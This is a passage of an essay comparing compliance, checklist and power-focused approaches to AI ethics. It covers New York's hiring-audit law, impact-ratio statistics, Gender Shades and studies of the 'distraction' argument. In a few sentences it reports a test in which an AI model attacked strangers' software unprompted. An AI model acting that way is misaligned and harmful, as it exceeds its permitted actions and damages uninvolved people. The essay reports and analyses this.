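| Question | Has the patient had antibiotics in the last 60 minutes? | What is each group's selection rate, compared with the highest? | Whether the software picks people who can do the job |
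| Evidence | The anaesthetist's answer | Data on past applicants | People whose race or sex nobody recorded, and people who never applied |
| Sign-off | The team hears the answer before the surgeon cuts | An auditor signs a report | The power to stop |

The surgical version loses little because earlier research had linked the antibiotics to fewer infections, and a team that hears "no" can correct the omission at once. No comparable research shows that a particular ratio makes hiring fair, so whoever drafts the requirement has to choose the standard. Every later step then misses whatever the drafter leaves out. A rule that tested the health program only for calibration, for example, would have missed the patients' lack of access to care. Readers may also take the signature to mean that the result was acceptable, when it may certify only that an auditor did the calculation.

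### The surgical evidence

The best-known evidence for checklists comes from eight hospitals in eight cities, including Seattle, London, Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. In 2007 and 2008 they introduced a 19-item list from the World Health Organization. The surgical team stops three times: before anaesthesia, before the incision and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm the patient's identity and the operation, and introduce themselves by name and role. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) compared about 3,700 patients treated before the change with about 3,950 treated afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11% to 7%.

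Ontario then introduced surgical checklists across the province. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after, covering more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The result is compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth in the odds of death to a slight rise, but not with a fall close to the near-halving in the eight hospitals.

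The earlier study's limitations may explain part of the difference. It had no comparison hospitals, so it could not separate the checklist's effect from other improvements in the same months, and the fall in mortality amounted to about 24 deaths. Ontario's patients were also safer to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

The rest probably lies in how people used the list. The eight hospitals had volunteered, and local teams introduced the checklist and trained their colleagues. In Ontario, the government made hospitals publish their compliance rates, and the hospitals reported using the list in nearly all operations. In a commentary published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape thought the most likely explanation was that many teams were not really using it. Figures from the eight hospitals make this plausible. Researchers there tracked six basic safety steps, and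 even after the checklist was introduced, teams completed all six for only 57% of patients, up from 34%. Hospitals that report near-perfect compliance may be counting completed forms even when teams skipped some of the steps.

Training seems to matter too. Neily and colleagues (2010) studied American veterans' hospitals that combined checklists and briefings with teamwork training. Surgical deaths fell by 18% over a year in the 74 hospitals that had done the training, compared with 7% in 34 that had not yet started. Like the employee surveys, this suggests that rules do more where people have their own reasons to follow them and can speak up when someone doesn't.

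### Checklists and disclosure in AI

By 2020 many organisations had published checklists for ethical AI, mostly without involving the people who would have to use them. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design a fairness checklist. The practitioners said that fairness work depended on a few committed individuals, who risked their standing when they raised concerns and slowed a product down. They thought a checklist could make raising such concerns a normal part of the job. They also feared that colleagues would reduce fairness to ticking boxes, so they wanted items that started a discussion and fitted into their existing work. The study recorded what practitioners wanted but did not measure whether any system became fairer.

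In March 2024 the OECD's catalogue listed 703 tools for AI ethics. Kijewski, Ronchi and Vayena (2024), in *The rise of checkbox AI ethics*, examined 17 earlier reviews of such tools, about half of them concerned with health. Most of the tools were for designing and developing AI systems, and few were for monitoring them in use. Many required skills and time that small organisations lacked. Hardly anyone had checked whether the tools worked, so a hospital choosing among them had far less evidence to go on than one choosing a surgical checklist.

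More recently, *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined whether companies publicly acknowledge 24 risks from AI. The study covered the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900. It drew on 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model did the first sorting, and human reviewers checked every company's result for every risk. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. For the largest 1,000, the estimate is 62%, plus or minus eight points.

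Companies acknowledged discrimination more often than any other risk, with 41% of the top 100 doing so. None of the 100 acknowledged that AI might concentrate power, or that competition might lead developers to neglect safety, although a panel of 272 experts had put both among the five most severe risks. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged misalignment. Saeri and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with companies reporting what threatens their own finances and neglecting harms to the public. There are also laws against discrimination and established ways to measure it, so a company's lawyers know what to write about it.

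These figures show what companies disclose rather than what they do, since a company may manage a risk without mentioning it, or mention it and do nothing. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no publicly traded shares when the researchers chose it. Still, 71 of the top 100 companies described some measure against AI risks but rarely said which risk it was for, which makes it very hard for an outsider to judge whether the measure is adequate.

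### A law that requires an audit

New York City's Local Law 144 is a better test of compliance because it is binding and several groups have checked how employers responded. The City Council passed it in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. The detailed rules, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), took effect on 5 July 2023.

The law covers software that "substantially assists" or replaces human discretion in hiring and promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, post a summary of the results, and notify candidates in the city.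 The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, though the employer need not provide one. A violation can cost up to $1,500 a day. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer whose software does badly can post the results and keep using it, subject to other laws against discrimination.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may have had no software covered by the law, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside its definition, perhaps because the score counted for no more than an interview did. Nobody outside a company can tell which is true of it. Wright and colleagues draw a lesson about how much discretion lawmakers should leave to the companies they regulate. *Auditing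 the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found only 44 public reports, covering 116 audits, by early November 2024.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review that called the city's first two years of enforcing Local Law 144 "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). Timko and Schmidt, whose firm works on bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to send the complaint to the employer it was about. DCWP had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, in matters such as the auditor's independence and the data used. All 32 companies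 had at least published something, and an employer that posted nothing had even less reason to expect a check. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited.

Killingsworth describes how the economist Gary Becker decided in the 1960s that it made sense to park illegally in New York, after comparing the price of a garage with the fine multiplied by his chance of getting a ticket. An employer who reasoned the same way about Local Law 144 would have weighed a fine of $1,500 a day against a close to zero chance of having to pay it.

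By late 2026 that chance had probably risen. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, describes an agency with more money, more staff and a more aggressive approach under Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. The warning is about DCWP's work in general, though, and the agency has to divide its attention between hiring software and everything else it polices. The City Council also held an oversight hearing on AI in October, as CBS News reported in *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026).

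### What the numbers can and cannot reveal

The main measure in a New York audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply for a job, and the software selects the following numbers from each group.

| Group | Selected, out of 100 | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 50 | 0.83 |
| Black men | 60 | 1.00 |
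| White women | 60 | 1.00 |
| Black women | 40 | 0.67 |

The software selects 110 of 200 men (55%) and 100 of 200 women (50%), a ratio of 0.91. It selects 110 of 200 white applicants and 100 of 200 Black applicants, so the ratio by race is also 0.91. American regulators have long used 0.8 as a rule of thumb, treating a lower ratio as a sign of possible discrimination, so the software looks acceptable by both sex and race. Yet the ratio for Black women is 0.67. An auditor who reported only sex and race separately would miss this, because the high rates for Black men and white women raise the averages for Black applicants and for women. The New York rules deserve credit for requiring intersectional figures, one for each combination of sex and race.

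Those figures are reliable only if each group has enough people. If only ten Black women had applied and four had succeeded, against six of ten in the top group, the ratio would still be 0.67, but chance could easily explain it. The rules let auditors leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids meaningless numbers, but it also means an audit may not show how the smallest minorities fare.

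Another problem arises with software that scores people instead of simply accepting or rejecting them, because the rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If half of 100 men score 90 and half 45, while half of 100 women score 60 and half 20, the median lies between 45 and 60. Half of each group is above it, so the ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews the top 50 people, all of them will be men. *Local Law 144* (2023), a critique of the law's statistics, found that this measure seemed to underestimate bias in a range of theoretical examples and could do the same on real recruitment data.

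Even a complete and accurate audit would not show whether the software can recognise a good candidate. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an interview app's questions entirely in German and got 6 out of 9 for her English. Choosing candidates by lottery would bring every impact ratio close to 1. The required figures also don't cover age or disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine the software alone or the whole decision. If the audit covers only the software, managers could choose mostly men from a balanced shortlist without affecting the published ratio. No ratio can show whether the employer should be using the software at all, or whether applicants had any say in what it selects for.

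### Why principles work better in medicine

Medicine also relies on general principles. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt argued that they work there because of four things that AI development lacks. Doctors share an aim with their patients and have a duty to put the patient's interests first, whereas developers work for companies whose interests may conflict with those of users. Doctors inherit a long tradition of good practice, but AI developers come from many backgrounds and share no such tradition. Hospitals have tested ways of turning principles into decisions, such as ethics committees. Doctors who betray a patient can be sued or lose the right to practise.

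One reply to Mittelstadt is that medicine didn't always have these things either. American government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades in the Tuskegee study, which ended in 1972, and the Belmont Report was part of the response. Carissa Véliz, in *Three things digital ethics can learn from medical ethics* (2019), credits codes, committees and respect for autonomy with much of medicine's progress and recommends that digital ethics copy them. Her proposal is more a plan for closing the gap Mittelstadt describes than an objection to his argument, and he also suggested licensing the developers of high-risk AI. Laws such as the EU's AI Act have since supplied some of the missing accountability.

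Elizabeth Seger, in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022), accepts that principles make a poor starting point for detailed rules, but thinks they are useful mainly for influencing the culture in which developers work. The surveys of employees partly support this, since programmes that people associate with values do better than those they associate with policing. But the same research suggests that a published statement achieves little on its own, and that employees judge a company by how its managers behave.

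Mittelstadt's point about accountability seems to me the hardest to answer, and the New York law illustrates it. Auditors there must be independent, but they need no licence or particular qualification, and they choose much of the evidence. An auditor who finds a ratio of 0.67 can only record it, whereas a surgeon can refuse to operate and a hospital's ethics board can refuse to let a trial begin.

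### Compliance on the five tests

Compliance gives practitioners clearer instructions than the long-term approach does. An employer who knows that Local Law 144 applies also knows what to commission, what to post and by when. Deciding whether the law applies is harder, and employers have the most freedom and the most to gain in that decision.

Checklists help busy people remember familiar dangers. They are little help with a new one, such as a model that attacks strangers' software during a test, until somebody has recognised the danger and written a requirement for it.

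Whether people obey a rule that goes against their interests depends on enforcement and on how they understand the penalty. Killingsworth describes several day-care centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. Lateness nearly doubled, apparently because parents now saw it as something they could buy. But merely requiring disclosure can change behaviour. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of British listed companies, which cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers once the government made them report the figures. Local Law 144 relies on similar pressure from publicity, which is weak when so few employers publish anything.

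Compliance is most useful for letting outsiders check what organisations do. Almost every criticism of the New York law is based on documents that employers had to publish or records that state auditors could examine. Voluntary reporting gives outsiders much less to check. Under the Hiroshima AI Process, an international reporting scheme for organisations that develop or use AI, a company can describe how it manages risks without naming any of them.

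Compliance rules and their enforcement can be corrected, but slowly. Before the law took effect, DCWP changed its measure for scoring software from a comparison of average scores to the share above the median, and critics found that both measures could miss bias. After the Comptroller's review, DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It would not commit to looking for violations without a complaint, or to finding out why complaints were so rare. Many applicants never learn that software rejected them, so they don't know to complain.

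## What does an ethics that starts from power ask for?

An auditor would call the lack of objections from New York's rejected applicants a gap in enforcement. Someone who takes the power-focused approach would consider it the most important fact about the case, because the people with the best reason to object have no way to do so.

### Kinds of power

The political scientist Robert Dahl defined power in 1957 as one person's ability to get another to do what they would not otherwise do. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) distinguishes three ways of exercising this power: making someone's life better or worse, changing their options, and changing what they believe or want. AI can do all three. When a driver missed a payment on a leased car, the bank once had to send debt collectors, who might fail. Now software can disable the car until the driver pays. Even if the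 penalty is no harsher, it is nearly certain, so the bank has more power over the driver.

Power to set the agenda is harder to see. Dahl studied who got their way in public disputes in New Haven, Connecticut, and concluded that no single elite ran the city. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that powerful people can also keep a grievance from ever coming up for a decision. During the COVID-19 pandemic, companies settled a question about contact tracing before governments could. Phone apps were most promising if human tracers could use their data, but this might have required a central database of people's contacts. The apps worked properly on most phones only through a system that Google and Apple controlled, and the two companies chose a more private design that could not help human tracers. Lazar leaves open whether this was the right balance, but objects that the companies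 should not have been the ones to decide.

Steven Lukes added in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that power works best when it shapes what people want, so that no conflict arises. Someone who has never imagined a different kind of news feed will not ask for one. But an outsider can't easily tell whether people's contentment is real or manufactured. The anthropologist James Scott, who studied slavery and serfdom, found that people who seemed to accept their position often dissented in private, so people who stay silent may understand their grievance perfectly well.

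No single person exercises structural power. In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2003) describes Sandy, a single mother and sales clerk who has to move because a developer has bought her building. She can't afford a flat near her work, so she finds a cheaper one farther away and spends her savings on a car to commute. The landlord then asks for the usual deposit of three months' rent, which she can't pay, and she faces homelessness. Nobody has broken a rule, and a letting agent even went out of his way to help. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), Young says structural injustice exists when institutions together put large categories of people under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation, while giving others power or abundant resources.

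The health program that underrated Black patients fits this definition, since many institutions together had determined who could get care. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) describes how such a causal chain can produce injustice without anyone being to blame at any particular point. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) applies Young's theory to an example from research itself, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models. A laboratory has good reason to report its score on a famous test, since customers and journalists look for it. But as competing becomes more expensive, the prestige goes increasingly to rich laboratories, and the tests they compete on influence what everyone else builds. Branford and Kraft cite a study of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which contained too many questions about men and Western places.

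Lazar prefers to reserve the word "power" for agents, and says that structures help explain why some agents have it. This distinction affects the choice of remedy. Nobody can change a language or a housing market by decree, but Lazar's *Lecture I* (2024) points out that Mark Zuckerberg could decide to change Facebook's news feed for billions of people. Large AI systems can be as pervasive as a social structure and still have an owner whom critics can hold responsible.

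He measures power by its degree (how much difference it makes to someone), its scope (how much of their life it covers) and its concentration (how many people are subject to the same agent). Small effects on many people can add up, so a platform with little power over any one voter can still decide an election. If ten million voters are evenly split and the platform persuades one in 200 of those on one side to switch, it moves 25,000 votes and creates a majority of 50,000.

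### Three versions of the approach

In a 2020 essay in *Nature*, the computer scientist Pratyusha Kalluri urged researchers to ask how AI shifts power instead of whether it is good or fair. "Good" and "fair" are flexible words, and the people who build a system usually get to interpret them. Kalluri complained that most research gives decision-makers better information about other people, while very little helps those people investigate, contest, influence or dismantle a system. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) cites the essay in describing a self-reinforcing process in which the companies with the largest market share have the most data, computing power and talent, so they build the best products and gain more of the market.

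Kalluri's question is easier to use than a complete theory of justice, because it only requires comparing who could do what before and after the system arrived. But it doesn't determine which shifts in power are good. For example, a tax authority that uses AI to catch rich evaders gains power, and many people would approve.

Rosalie Waelen makes a more general claim, that AI ethics is already a critical theory. Critical theory, which began with a group of German philosophers in the 1930s, tries to change society as well as understand it, and its goal is emancipation, or freedom from domination. In Waelen's analysis, transparency lets people find out how a decision about them was made, and privacy lets them control who knows what about them, so both increase what people can do. Justice and accountability protect people from what others can do to them. If Waelen is right, the principles have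 the common aim that Mittelstadt thought they lacked, and an analysis of power may also reveal problems that no list of principles mentions.

This interpretation suits privacy better than physical safety. If a surgical robot injures a patient because of a loose screw, calling the injury a form of domination explains nothing, and Waelen accepts that the principle of avoiding harm is less closely tied to power. A common aim also doesn't settle conflicts between principles. Contact tracing, for example, set privacy against health, and people can describe both as forms of empowerment.

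Mühlhoff is the most demanding of the three about method. In *The Ethics of AI* he proposes two steps, critique and then normative judgement. Critique means asking how the present arrangement came to look natural, whose interests it serves, and how one's own assumptions grew out of it. For example, an ethicist who begins by asking which criteria a program should use to rank job applicants has already accepted that a program will rank them. In the manifesto that forms the book's *Conclusion*, Mühlhoff tells scholars who are used to questioning everything that they cannot put off normative judgement for ever, and must support regulation that controls imbalances of power.

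The manifesto also contains questions a practitioner could take into a meeting. Here they are, with possible answers for hiring software like New York's.

| Subject | Mühlhoff's question | A possible answer for hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Who will benefit, and who won't? | Employers save time. Applicants gain only if the software judges them better than a manager would. |
| Power | Who gains power, and whom does the technology exploit or oppress? | Employers and vendors apply standards that applicants cannot see. |
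| Participation | Who gets a hearing, and who doesn't? | Employers choose the software and auditors examine it. Rejected applicants may not know it exists. |
| Business model | How does the product make money? | Employers pay for it, so vendors have more reason to please them than applicants. |

An auditor could complete everything that Local Law 144 requires without asking any of these questions.

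### Intersectionality, from General Motors to face analysis

In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors* (1976), five Black women challenged the company's practice of laying off its newest workers first. General Motors had hired no Black women at the plant before 1964, so those hired later had little seniority and lost their jobs in a recession. The court saw no sex discrimination because the company had hired women before 1964, although those women were white. It suggested that the plaintiffs pursue their race claim by joining another lawsuit, and refused to let them combine the two claims. The court would not recognise an injury specific to Black women, even though the law protected both Black people and women.

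The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used the case in 1989 to introduce intersectionality, the idea that race, sex and other social positions combine to produce disadvantages that none of them would explain alone. Separate impact ratios for sex and for race can miss discrimination against Black women in the same way. Subdividing the data addresses only part of Crenshaw's point, because she also criticized the court for treating white women's experience as the standard for sex discrimination and Black men's as the standard for race discrimination.

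Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru brought this idea to AI in *Gender Shades* (2018). They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and measured how often three commercial programs wrongly guessed a person's sex from their face.

| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
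| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |

Face++ shows most clearly why it mattered to test skin colour and gender together. It was as accurate for darker-skinned men as for lighter-skinned men, so a test on men alone would have found no difference by skin colour.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018, after the companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not covered, had rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. The contrast suggests that publicly naming the first three companies got them to act, although they might have improved anyway.

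### Is fixing bias a free service to industry?

Mühlhoff would be unimpressed by that improvement. Researchers who detect bias and measure fairness, he writes, provide "a welcome (free) service to the industry", which should be doing the work itself. They find the faults, the company fixes them, and the product sells better. More accurate face analysis may even make surveillance of Black women more effective. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) gives the example of software that detects abusive messages and rates African American English as more toxic than mainstream American English. A developer could correct the scores without asking why mainstream American English counts as normal.

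The later history of face analysis counts against the simplest form of the charge. In June 2020 IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended sales of its software to the police, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police forces until there was a national law. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature that guessed people's sex. By then it had largely corrected the errors that *Gender Shades* had found, so those errors can hardly explain the decision. The measurements were not the only cause of these changes. The 2020 announcements came within weeks of the police killing of George Floyd, during nationwide protests, and Buolamwini had spent two years campaigning as well as publishing.

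Amsterdam offers a clearer example of a project ended because of what was measured. The city developed a program called Smart Check to choose welfare applications for investigation. Tests showed that an early version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than others, so the developers adjusted it. In a 2023 pilot on real applications, the adjusted version instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city abandoned the program. A council that included welfare recipients had opposed it for a more basic reason, that it treated applicants as suspects, but the city did not stop until the pilot went badly.

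Other cases fit Mühlhoff's description better. Obermeyer's team worked with the health program's developer on a version that predicted health as well as cost. This reduced the measured bias by 84% but gave patients no more say. ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS started a large academic literature on fairness, but courts kept using the program. Measuring bias tends to lead developers to repair a system when repairs are easy, and to withdraw it when repair fails or the public is already angry. Mühlhoff's full claim allows for this, since he says work on bias backfires unless it also confronts the profits behind the system, as the campaign over face analysis did. His claim that people who measure fairness are not doing ethics "in the more ambitious sense" is harder to defend, because the campaigners would have had much less evidence without their figures.

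### Can an analysis of power settle a choice?

Critics doubt that the word "power" is precise enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* notes that theorists often regard power as an essentially contested concept, one whose meaning remains in dispute, and that even among feminists it has been treated as a resource, as domination and as empowerment. Suppose a city is deciding whether to replace caseworkers with software. Claimants would no longer depend on the mood of one official, so the degree of power over each of them might fall. But power would become more concentrated, because whoever controls the software would affect every claimant at once. Lazar's measures reveal this trade-off but provide no way to weigh degree against concentration.

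Fairness is also contested, as defenders of a power-based ethics can point out, but the rival definitions in the COMPAS dispute were precise enough for mathematicians to prove that a program usually cannot satisfy both. Accounts of power are not precise enough for such a proof, so people who disagree about a case may not discover where they disagree.

A separate objection is that exposing a power relation does not show that it is wrong. Teachers have power over pupils, and judges over defendants. Lazar agrees, and criticises colleagues who write as if naming power were enough to condemn it. Some algorithmic power protects people. Strangers could grope users' avatars in Meta's virtual world until the company added a boundary that made this impossible. Someone has to govern a place where people can harass one another, because otherwise the weaker ones are left exposed.

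Lazar's own account explains when suspicion is justified. Power over people exposes them to interference, places them below someone else, and takes decisions away from them as a group. It therefore appears to conflict with liberty, equality and self-determination. To answer these objections, whoever holds the power must use it for good ends, follow proper procedures, and have the authority to hold it. Lazar calls these the "what", "how" and "who" questions. Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions to remove posts, often reaches reasonable conclusions by careful procedures. In his view, it still fails on "who" because the company created it unilaterally and users never authorised it.

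This is the best available answer to the charge that critics of power only criticise. The "how" question leads to familiar requirements such as reasons, appeals and independent review. Authority is much harder to arrange. Lazar wants it to come from the community subject to the power, through democratic procedures. That community is fairly clear for a city's welfare software, but no existing body could vote on behalf of a chatbot's users in a hundred countries. Lazar presents his framework as only a general one.

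### What an engineer could do

No engineer can abolish inequality in health care by rewriting a program, but Young offers a way to think about what an engineer should do. Her example is clothing factories where workers endure long hours, abuse and unsafe conditions. Under the usual model of responsibility, liability, the people responsible are those whose actions caused the harm. This model properly applies to a manager who has workers beaten, but it doesn't cover the retailer, the shopper or the competitor whose low prices put the factory under pressure. Under Young's social connection model, everyone who contributes to an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it, even if they deserve no blame for the past. In the 2003 lecture she suggests that what each person should do depends on their connection to the injustice, their power to influence it, how much they benefit from it and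 their interest in changing it.

By that standard, the engineer who selected health costs as a proxy is less responsible than the hospital's managers, but better able than most people to notice the problem and raise it. Technical choices can also go beyond correcting a score. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* considers changing how predictions affect people's lives. For example, a court that can predict who will miss a hearing could offer those people reminders and a lift instead of putting them in jail. Engineers can also refuse to do the work. After thousands of Google employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the American military, the company decided not to renew the contract. One engineer acting alone would probably have had to look for another job without changing the company's decision.

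The most common practical recommendation is to listen to the people affected. Birhane and Cummins (2019), in *Algorithmic Injustices*, called for solutions that centre the groups that algorithms harm most. Data & Society's *Shaping AI Systems By Shifting Power* describes a laboratory founded on the idea that affected people's questions should drive any evaluation. *Position* (2025), which argues for a "right to AI", borrows a ladder of participation that Sherry Arnstein devised for city planning in 1969. The ladder runs from token consultation to real control, and most corporate listening exercises would be on the lower rungs.

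But members of an affected group often disagree with each other. When Californians voted in 2020 on whether app-based drivers should remain independent contractors, drivers campaigned on both sides. Some wanted an employee's protections and others wanted to choose their hours. Companies and unions can always find a driver who agrees with them. Lukes's idea makes this worse if people use it carelessly, because an activist can dismiss any driver who disagrees as a victim of manipulation.

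Intersectionality partly explains such disagreements, since full-time drivers and those who work a few evenings occupy different positions. These differences also make representation harder, because any spokesperson will represent some members better than others. The democratic reply is that disagreement calls for a fair procedure, with elected representatives and a recorded minority view, and that nobody demands unanimity from shareholders either. This is a good reply, but it means affected people may choose an option their academic supporters dislike.

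### Is the fear of autonomous AI hype?

Some power-focused critics think that warnings about uncontrollable AI are largely a product of the industry. Mühlhoff calls AI "a hype", a label that sells products and attracts money for what people used to call automation. He also objects to describing AI systems as autonomous agents. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, observed that governments and large companies were leading the new enthusiasm for safety, and feared it would make systems that do hidden structural harm look respectable. A program that rejects applicants for reasons related to race, without explaining its decisions, might pass as safe because nobody could see the discrimination.

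There is evidence of overselling. Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 with a score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, without disclosing that it had paid for the test's creation. They recommend scepticism about claims of human-like reasoning because the people making those claims profit from them. That motive to exaggerate is a good reason to distrust a company's account of its own score, but it does not show that the system lacks the ability.

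The case for concern in 2026 also does not depend on scores. In AISI's July test, Claude Mythos 5 attacked strangers without being told to. AISI and Anthropic both published accounts of the episode even though it reflected poorly on them, so autonomous action by AI is not just a marketing story.

Mühlhoff's worry about language is more justified. "The AI attacked a software project" leaves out the officials who had left internet access on, the company that built the model, and the maintainer, who never agreed to take part in an experiment. Blaming the machine can protect all the people with power over it. But a description that mentioned only people would also be inaccurate, because they did not order the attack and discovered it only afterwards. Lazar's view allows for both points. He thinks a system very likely exercises power itself if it can substantially affect people, could have acted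 otherwise, and is not under anyone's effective control. The system need not be conscious or morally responsible, and people can exercise power through it at the same time.

Mühlhoff might answer that he recommends his description of AI because of what it lets people question, not because it is truer. He says this in the manifesto, but he also says there that treating AI as if it were human is metaphysically wrong. If the standard is usefulness to critics, it is hard to see what an AI system could do that would count against the description.

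### How well it works in practice

The approach is most useful when an organisation is still deciding whether to build or buy a system. It can use Mühlhoff's questions to identify and stop a bad project before spending much on it. The questions are less helpful to a developer who has to choose a threshold on a short deadline. Lazar's procedural requirements are more useful to someone designing an appeals process.

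An ethics that starts from power reveals harms that the other approaches overlook, including those that occur when everyone behaves normally. It focuses on people such as the patients who couldn't get to a doctor, the Black women at General Motors and the maintainer in AISI's test. It makes it easier to miss accidents that could hurt anybody and dangers that have no victims yet, unless those dangers come from somebody's growing control over others. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes an anonymous expert who fears a danger of that last kind, in which three large AI companies sell data to a government that uses it for surveillance.

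When people stand to lose a lot by giving up control, a moral argument about power won't move them unless a court, a union, an election or a protest backs it, and the effect of a protest may fade when it ends. In 2023, three years after IBM announced that it was giving up general-purpose facial recognition, journalists reported that it had signed a contract to supply the British government with a biometrics system that included facial matching. IBM replied that this was not the general-purpose technology it had given up.

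Outsiders can check much of the evidence. Buolamwini and Gebru needed only public photographs and access to commercial software, so others could repeat their study. Claims that people have learned to want what suits a company are far harder to test.

To correct its own mistakes, the approach asks its users to examine their assumptions and listen to people who know what a system does to them. Mühlhoff's book, however, is meant to persuade "sympathetic readers" rather than sceptics. That may be a sensible way to build a political movement, but an organisation that follows it could easily fail to hear from the people most likely to notice its errors.

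## Do the approaches compete for attention, money and people?

Critics who think people exaggerate the danger of uncontrollable AI often add that merely discussing it does harm, because the discussion takes attention and resources away from people whom AI is already hurting. This is the distraction argument. It has three premises:

1. Attention, money and skilled people are limited.
2. Existential risk takes a growing share of them.
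3. That share would otherwise go to reducing present harms.

Someone who thinks extinction is likely could accept all three premises and still consider the diversion worthwhile. The last premise is the hardest to test because it concerns what donors, journalists and lawmakers would have done if they had heard less about extinction.

The argument is best known from the public quarrel set off by the pause letter of March 2023, though Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo had made a similar complaint in *Nature* in 2016. In June 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI posed risks today. They argued that such talk encouraged nations to race each other and let a small group of technology executives dominate the debate about regulation. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, points out that the subject had by then reached the White House and 10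 Downing Street.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out a more detailed version of the argument, in which talk of existential risk inflates investment, gives executives too much influence over policy, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and draws politicians towards laws about systems that don't exist yet. They ask whether each supposed effect has happened, whether such talk caused it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the alarm. That is plausible, though they offer little evidence for it beyond its simplicity. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter.

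### What headlines do to people's concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the most direct test, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. It consisted of three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first and third took place in the United States, and the second was split between the United States and the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

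Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened. The table gives the effect of the headlines about existential risk. The p-value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some apparent effects by luck.

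| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
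| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
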